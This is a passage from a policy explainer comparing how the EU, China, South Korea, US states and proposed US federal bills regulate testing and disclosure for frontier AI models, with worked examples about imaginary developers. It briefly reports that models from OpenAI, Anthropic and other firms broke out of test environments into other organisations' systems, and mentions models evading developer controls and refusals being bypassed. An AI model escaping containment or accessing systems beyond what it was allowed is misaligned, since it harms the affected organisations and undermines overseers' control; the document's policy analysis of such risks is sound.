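Alder must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The office does not have to approve the report before release. If the office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials might then receive the detailed test results three weeks after customers start using the model. Alder must update the report whenever something materially undermines the report's reasoning, and usually every six months for its most capable models.

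US state law relies on publication, while under the EU Code developers send the details to a regulator. The Code requires Alder to publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and Alder can remove sensitive commercial information. California requires a public summary whether or not it is necessary for those purposes.

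### Outside evaluators and two ways around them

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires outsiders to evaluate the model, in addition to the company's own staff. These evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This goes further than the Illinois audit, because the outsiders test the model instead of checking whether the company followed its own rules.

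A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the danger. These conditions will be hard to meet for a model that advances the frontier, though they may be easy for one that trails it. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. The reference can be a model that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider tested it.

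The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. It may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The requirement is therefore weaker when there are few qualified evaluators.

Companies opposed the requirement even with these exceptions. CSIS reports that industry thought it went beyond the AI Act, which permits internal evaluation, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry had a point, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. But so did Bengio, because a regulator that receives only the developer's own results has little independent evidence to check them against.

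After release, signatories to the Code must also offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible disclosure, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

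### Who signed, and which dates moved

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive, and no Chinese company appeared on the first list of signatories, according to TechInformed.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. Meta, for example, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signatories have an easier route because the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code, as the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* explains. However, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the law.

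The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* records that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the enforcement powers did. It postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in other products. The Commission's updated texts of Articles 52 and 53 show no amendments. The more relevant change for frontier developers is the AI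 Office's wider enforcement role, one of eight changes in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### China's question banks and pass marks

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public within the country. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, however much computing power went into the model. In practice, providers do this before opening the service to the public.

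The Measures contain the legal duty, and technical documents explain how to meet it, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first final version of the technical requirements, TC260-003, in February 2024. It defined an acceptable answer as one free of 31 listed risks, according to the text in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

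A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. Its English version is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the filing process, so a company that wants to open a service has good reason to meet it.

The standard's reference method has three numerical tests of a model's answers. The provider prepares the test questions and updates them at least once a month.

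| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

For the first test, the provider checks one sample of answers by hand and another with technical tools such as keyword searches. The model must reach 90% in both. The test applies to the model's output before any filter in the finished product removes bad answers.

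The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first covers breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second covers discrimination. The third covers commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and the fourth covers harm to other people's rights, such as privacy. The last covers inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

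The standard also bars providers from training on a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 training items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

These tests are somewhat useful because they measure ordinary answers across many subjects, and the third stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. That test's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a model that refuses to discuss China at all will fail.

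But a model can have a high average score and still have a serious weakness. Suppose a provider's 2,000 questions include the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. The model could give an unacceptable answer to every one and still score 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test might also miss the problem. If a bank of 500 questions includes the minimum of 20 on terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that refused every question except those would score 96% and pass.

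Meeting the pass marks is also weak evidence about the dangers that most concern American and European lawmakers. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of control over a model. Some dangerous answers might fall under broader headings, such as harm to national security, but the tests measure how a model answers questions, not what it can do. Alder-4 could pass by declining to discuss pathogens, yet a user who tricked it into cooperating, or retrained it to remove the refusals, might still complete six steps of the planning exercise. The standard also calls for providers to check their models for hidden backdoors and monitor for attacks, but neither task is scored.

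It is also unclear how strictly the authorities apply the standard. In a note on the translation, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether they can enforce its stricter measures in an industry where competition is fierce and models change quickly.

### South Korea's duties and its grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Different parts of the Act cover powerful ("high-performance") AI and AI that companies use in sensitive settings ("high-impact" AI). A system can fall under both, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

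Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies with high-performance AI to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not set a minimum result that a system must achieve. The criteria for coverage include training compute above 10^26 operations, use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. By Epoch AI's estimates, very few models would have met the compute criterion when the law took effect.

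The Act also applies to foreign companies. Those without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they pass any of several thresholds, such as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year or an average of one million daily users in Korea. The representative gives the ministry a contact in the country for models trained abroad.

For now, a company that ignores these duties risks little, because the ministry is deferring both fact-finding investigations and fines until at least January 2027. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Deferring investigations may matter more than deferring fines, because without an investigation the ministry may not find out that a company skipped its assessment.

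Even after that, companies may not be fined easily. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for fines that include defying a corrective order, refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative. A company that neglects its risk assessment would therefore probably be ordered to fix the problem before being fined.

Critics think the government has weakened its own law. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry presents the delay as help for companies preparing to comply. That is a reasonable aim for a new law, but in the meantime the government learns little about whether companies are doing so.

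### Filing, publishing and passing a test

The best argument for the EU's approach is that a regulator can receive information that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish, such as transcripts of a model planning an attack or a list of ways around its safeguards. Its weakness is that it depends on a small number of officials having the time and skill to find the flaws. China requires a filing before a service opens, so officials can object before the public can use it. The EU's AI Office may receive a Model Report on the day of release or later, and then has to review a product already in use.

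More people read a report if it is published. An academic or a rival developer may recognise a weak biological test that an official would miss, and a customer can consider the result before buying. But companies have a reason to include less in public reports, because customers, journalists and opposing lawyers will read them. A developer that sells in both California and Europe must write for both the public and officials, and the AI Office could compare its public summary with the unredacted version. If the two conflicted, the public summary might breach California's ban on misleading statements, although EU confidentiality rules could make it hard for the AI Office to alert the state.

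China's standard sets a fixed pass mark but not the questions, so a service that scores 91% on an easy question bank passes and one that scores 88% on a hard bank fails, even though the second may be better. The method works reasonably well for banned content, because a reviewer can read an answer and judge it. It would be much harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, where the result depends on how hard the testers try. A law that barred models from completing more than five steps of Alder's exercise would also have to specify the steps, the tools, the prompts and the time allowed. Someone would then have to keep the exercise out of the training data and replace it as models improved.

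## What does the US federal government ask for now, and what would the bills in Congress add?

No federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model before release or to publish the results. The government relies on companies voluntarily giving it access to new models and on an accord with six companies, which have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills to replace these arrangements, the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, and each would let the government block a dangerous model. Congress has not passed any of them.

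### What companies have promised

The government's main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called CAISSI in some reports since November). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release, so that government scientists could test them and suggest improvements. CAISI is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to fix or withhold a model.

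CAISI is also not written into law, so a president can shrink or reorganise it without asking Congress. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have written the centre into law, given it $100 million a year and moved it out of the federal standards agency that houses it, according to the legal research group LawAI.

A few days before that draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. President Biden's 2023 order was compulsory, but it only required the largest developers to share their own red-teaming results. A government review could reveal more than a developer's own tests, just as outsiders with better prompts got a higher score from the imaginary Alder-4 than Alder's staff did. But under Trump's order, officials could test the model only if Alder agreed.

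Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) made the latest promises in an accord they signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. The accord contained four commitments and no dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The timetable followed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

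The White House says the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are a response to incidents earlier in the year in which several companies' models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

The promise to hire an auditor is the most useful of these promises and also the vaguest. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the findings or to wait for them before releasing a model. Alder could hire an auditor on 31 December, release its next model in January and receive the first audit report in the summer. Still, the promise comes a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois, which begin in 2028.

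The pledges are voluntary and the published deadlines carry no penalty, but state law might make some of them enforceable. Under California's SB 53, Alder would have to apply the new controls if it wrote them into its safety framework. It might also break the state's ban on misleading statements if it told the public that an auditor was monitoring its models for catastrophic risk when it had not hired one.

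### Does a release already need approval?

The government's role may be stronger than these documents imply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes a bill that would bar the release of any advanced model without federal approval. It says in passing that the bill would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If that is literally true, Alder already needs federal approval to release Alder-4.

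There is little evidence for this. Hashim and colleagues cite no law, order or blocked model to support the remark. The June order set up voluntary reviews, and the accord's pledges are also voluntary. If the law already required approval, members of Congress would have less reason to write bills requiring it.

But a voluntary review can work much like an approval. Suppose Alder gives officials early access to Alder-4, and they find a problem and ask the company to wait. Alder may not want to refuse an administration that buys AI services and decides which chips companies may export. Hashim and colleagues may have this pressure in mind. Some releases plausibly do wait for officials in practice, but no public rule requires them to.

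Alder would notice the difference if it disagreed with the officials. A licensing law would normally set the test they must apply and let Alder challenge a refusal in court. Under an informal arrangement, officials could object for reasons unrelated to safety, and the public might never find out. A company willing to annoy the government could also release its model despite the officials' objections.

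### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

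The sponsors then produced a narrower bill, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies much of the state laws and adds government-licensed assessors.

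The duties grow with the size of the company:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They must register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
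- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. They must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence.

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would therefore need a transparency report but not a safety framework.

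Under the bill, as under the state laws, developers would choose their own risk thresholds and run their own tests, and the annual audit would be similar to the one in Illinois. But the bill would give the federal government more influence over the framework than California has. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and would review them every year.

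The Under Secretary would also receive more information than the public. A developer could redact its published documents but would have to send the department full copies. If it first supplied a model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay publishing the transparency report until a wider release, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary immediately.

The bill's incident rules are broader than California's. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over it would count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers for an incident report require no harm. A state attorney general could ask to receive these reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

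The bill's ban on misleading statements is weaker than the one in California's SB 53, because it covers only statements in the transparency report, and only those the developer knows to be inaccurate or misleading. It would not apply if Alder exaggerated Alder-4's safety in a blog post or in testimony to a state committee.

#### A test of benefits against risks

Unlike the annual auditor, the IVO must judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

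Taken literally, the definition requires the assessor to compare a model's expected benefits with its expected losses. Suppose Alder expects Alder-4 to produce $20 billion in benefits, and the assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model is acceptable. If the chance is 1 in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model is unacceptable.

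No current test can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 400 chance. A score of six on a planning exercise shows that the model helps novices, but not how many people will try to build a weapon or how many will succeed. The definition also does not specify whose forecast of the benefits counts, and a developer's forecast will tend to be optimistic. The standard would be more predictable if the Under Secretary's rules defined it in terms assessors could measure. Under the current draft, each IVO would propose its own methods for the department to approve.

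The definition improves on the state laws because it lets an outsider conclude that a company's limits are too loose. If Alder raised its limit from five steps to seven, an IVO could tell the company and the Under Secretary that seven is too many and recommend a correction.

That advice might come after release, however. The IVO would report at least once every six months, but the assessment duty doesn't require it to examine a particular model before the model reaches customers. The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would have until a year after the department licensed the first available IVO to hire one. Even if the department issued that licence on the day its rules were due, some developers could wait until about 18 months after the bill's enactment to hire an IVO. The framework and annual audit would become compulsory after one year.

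#### Blocking power and state law

The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model by issuing emergency orders under a separate section of the bill, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The LessWrong commentary calls FRONTIER a "visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached, and criticizes it for still letting the government act only on large events.

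The July bill would override less state law than the June draft would have. Its override would cover three specific functions instead of AI development as a whole, and states could still regulate how AI is deployed.

Supporters presented this uniformity as a benefit. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Another supporter quoted there argued that tying the duties to large investments would spare smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

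A drawback is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Developers keep making models more capable without using more computing power. If a model trained with half of 10^26 operations were as dangerous as today's largest models, only Congress could bring it under the law.

### Trahan's revision

Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor, but Trahan has said she is still talking to him. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still relies on IVOs and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. They call it the least prescriptive of the three current proposals because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

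If a bill sets no such standards, assessors can update their methods without waiting for new regulations. But two assessors could then reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company might choose the one it expected to be more lenient.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would have the government itself test models. Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Members circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill.

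Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

This would change Alder's position more than any existing American law does. A federal evaluator could run the planning exercise before Alder's own programmers started using Alder-4. If the government had set the limit at five steps, Alder could not raise it to seven by publishing a justification. It would have to improve its safeguards or persuade the government to change the standard.

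The legislation outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from companies, with civil penalties for violations. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

Beyond testing, the draft would also let CAISI make companies set and respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into developing models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. A pre-release test examines one model at one moment, and if a far more capable model arrives a few weeks later, evaluators may not have suitable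 tests ready. A limit on the pace of development would give them time to prepare.

Jacobs defends the proposal by arguing that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy makes the more modest case that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that the bill would give them clear rules.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals but think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 April 2027, Alder would not face routine government testing until October 2028, and it might have released several new models by then.

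Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would first have to hire evaluators and write standards. It would compete for specialists with the companies it was testing, which can pay more. Embedding officials would also create security problems, since more people would have access to unreleased models and weights. And if the evaluators worked closely with Alder's staff for years, they might become reluctant to fail its models. These difficulties don't rule out government testing, but they make it doubtful that a small agency could properly test every internal model at every company.

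### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release on Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system run by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A developer of an advanced model would need approval before release, and IVOs would do the testing.

Licensing changes what happens when the government does nothing. If a bill only lets officials block a model, Alder can release it unless they act, so an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through. MONITOR would instead make Alder wait for the regulator's approval, so an overworked agency may keep a safe model off the market. Which mistake is worse depends on how common dangerous models are and how much damage one could do. Licensing makes more sense for models that could cause irreversible harm within days of release than for a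 minor upgrade that can do little more than the version already in use.

The table compares the main powers in the three proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925; later revised by Trahan | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| Outside checks | Licensed private assessors | Government evaluators inside companies | Licensed private assessors |
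| Timing of checks | July text: ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Before release or internal use | Before release |
| Standard | July text: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk; revision: no binding federal standard | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for federal approval |
| How the government stops a model | Order by the Commerce Department | Order by the Commerce Secretary | Refusal of approval |
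| State law | July text: overridden in three areas; revision: stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

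According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On that description, help with a chemical weapon would not be enough, although it counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

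The word "imminent" could make this power very hard to use before release. Suppose evaluators show that Alder-4 can guide a novice through most of the work on a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. Alder could argue that the risk is serious but not imminent. By the time the government had evidence of a plot, the model might have been available for months.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contains "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That could happen if courts took such a narrow law as a sign that Congress did not want officials to stop models using broader powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act. But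 it is unclear whether those powers let officials stop a release, so Hashim's claim that the draft would weaken current law is harder to establish than his claim that it is weaker than FRONTIER.

The draft would also override some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

### The stalled talks in the Senate

Senators came close to a bipartisan bill of their own in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the 10th that they might introduce it the following week. The negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and the government to be able to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan. The talks, which involved Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune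 and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, then stalled. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has put forward a separate framework.

Cruz also blocked a Senate bill that would have given reviewers access to models 45 days before release. The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act let a company publish its risk report on the day customers get the model, a weakness that a fixed review period would address. The 45 days are also longer than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as suitable for most tests. However, a company would have to hold back a finished model for 45 days or give reviewers an earlier version that might behave differently from the final one.

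Older proposals for compulsory testing have not advanced either. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers above a computing threshold would have had to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In mid-September 2026, the Senate still had no timetable for voting on Hawley's safety bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, or John Kennedy's planned "kill switch" bill, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

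### The argument over state law

Sponsors have changed their minds about state law within six months. The June draft would have suspended state rules on AI development for three years, and the July bill would have overridden them in three areas. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Advocacy groups had pressed for this in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. The groups asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They also wanted compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting these demands. Trahan's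 revision preserves state powers but does not set the binding standards the groups wanted.

The case for a single national rule depends partly on what that rule contains. If Congress adopted something like the SAFE AI Act, states would have less reason to regulate frontier models, and a company could fairly complain about having to meet several regulators' different standards. But if it passed only a transparency law and overrode state laws, Illinois could lose its audit requirement and get little in return. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that loss, but companies would still have to watch for new rules in every state where they operate.

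### What could pass, and when

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats will take control in January, according to Hashim and colleagues. But only one of the three current proposals, the SAFE AI Act, has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. A bill would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

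## Which developers, models, risks and moments should the duty cover?

Most current laws use training compute to decide which models the duty to test and disclose covers, and the American state laws also use revenue to decide which companies it covers. Both are rough measures of danger, and compute is becoming less reliable. When the duty begins matters more than it seemed to a year ago, because in the summer of 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests.

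### Why laws count computing power

Lawmakers need a proxy for danger that a company can work out in advance, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone tests them. Training compute is attractive, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, because it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold exempts small developers automatically.

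The specific numbers have less support. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when President Biden's 2023 order introduced it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research suggested that models above this threshold were especially likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters of California's SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4.

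A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year as companies train larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's range for 2027 is about 10 to 80 notable models above 10^26. The reported count has risen slowly so far. Kumar and Manning cited two public models above 10^26 in April 2025, and CSIS reported three in May 2026. Either growth has been slower than expected, or developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate their compute, in which case compute is harder to verify than CSET suggests.

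A law could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that rule to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, since a rival might train something much bigger. A dangerous model might also fall outside the law because newer models used far more compute.

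### How capability escapes the count

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. At the slowest rate, it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which is far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. At the fastest rate, it would take about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year, which is below both thresholds.

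A fixed threshold can therefore both cover ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones as training gets more efficient. The July FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which would help exclude ordinary models without helping to cover the dangerous ones.

Developers can also spend more computing power on inference, which is when a model runs. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it usually does better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24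 if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. None of the thresholds Ansari compares counts this extra inference compute.

Inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But counting inference toward the legal threshold would not solve the problem, because the total would rise with every customer. A harmless, popular chatbot could pass the threshold while a dangerous model with few users stayed below it.

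Even the amount of training compute can be disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. A company just under the threshold has an incentive to count in whatever way keeps it there, and two states with the same threshold might count differently. Ansari still thinks compute is useful as a first screen, as long as other rules cover what happens after training, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than rely on compute thresholds.

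### Revenue and spending

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers would not have to update the rule as often.

They also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security. A developer might have one model that acts skilfully on its own and a weaker one that knows hazardous biology, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. Rules for individual models can miss these risks, but a rule for the whole company can require it to manage them.

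California uses revenue instead of spending. In 2025, a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy to check and shows roughly what a company can afford, but it is a weak sign of danger. A research company with billions from investors may have a very capable model but no revenue.

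A spending test would cover that company, but could lead to disputes over accounting. The FRONTIER text closes one loophole by counting AI development spending regardless of how a company treats it for tax or in its accounts. Someone must still decide how much of a data centre's cost counts as development if the same chips also serve customers. A spending test also has the same weakness as a compute test, because better methods could let a company build a dangerous model cheaply.

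Coverage also depends on how a law combines the tests. The higher tiers in the FRONTIER text require both high revenue and high spending, so they exclude a heavily funded company without sales. A law that applied when either was high would cover that company.

### One company under three sets of rules

Suppose Birch, another imaginary developer, has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The figures include its affiliates, meaning any parent company or subsidiaries.

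| Rules | Classification | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer, the higher of two tiers | Revenue exceeded $500 million in the last calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large frontier developer, the middle of three tiers | The three years match the bill's 36-month period, and at least $1 billion of the spending was on AI development |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a model with presumed systemic risk | Birch places the model on the EU market and does not persuade the Commission that it poses no such risk |

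Birch's status in California depends on its revenue last year, which can't be determined from its three-year total alone. If its revenue has held steady or grown each year, it earned at least $667 million last year and is a large developer. If its revenue fell from $900 million to $700 million to $400 million, it is in the lower tier and would have to publish basic facts about its model, but not a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments.

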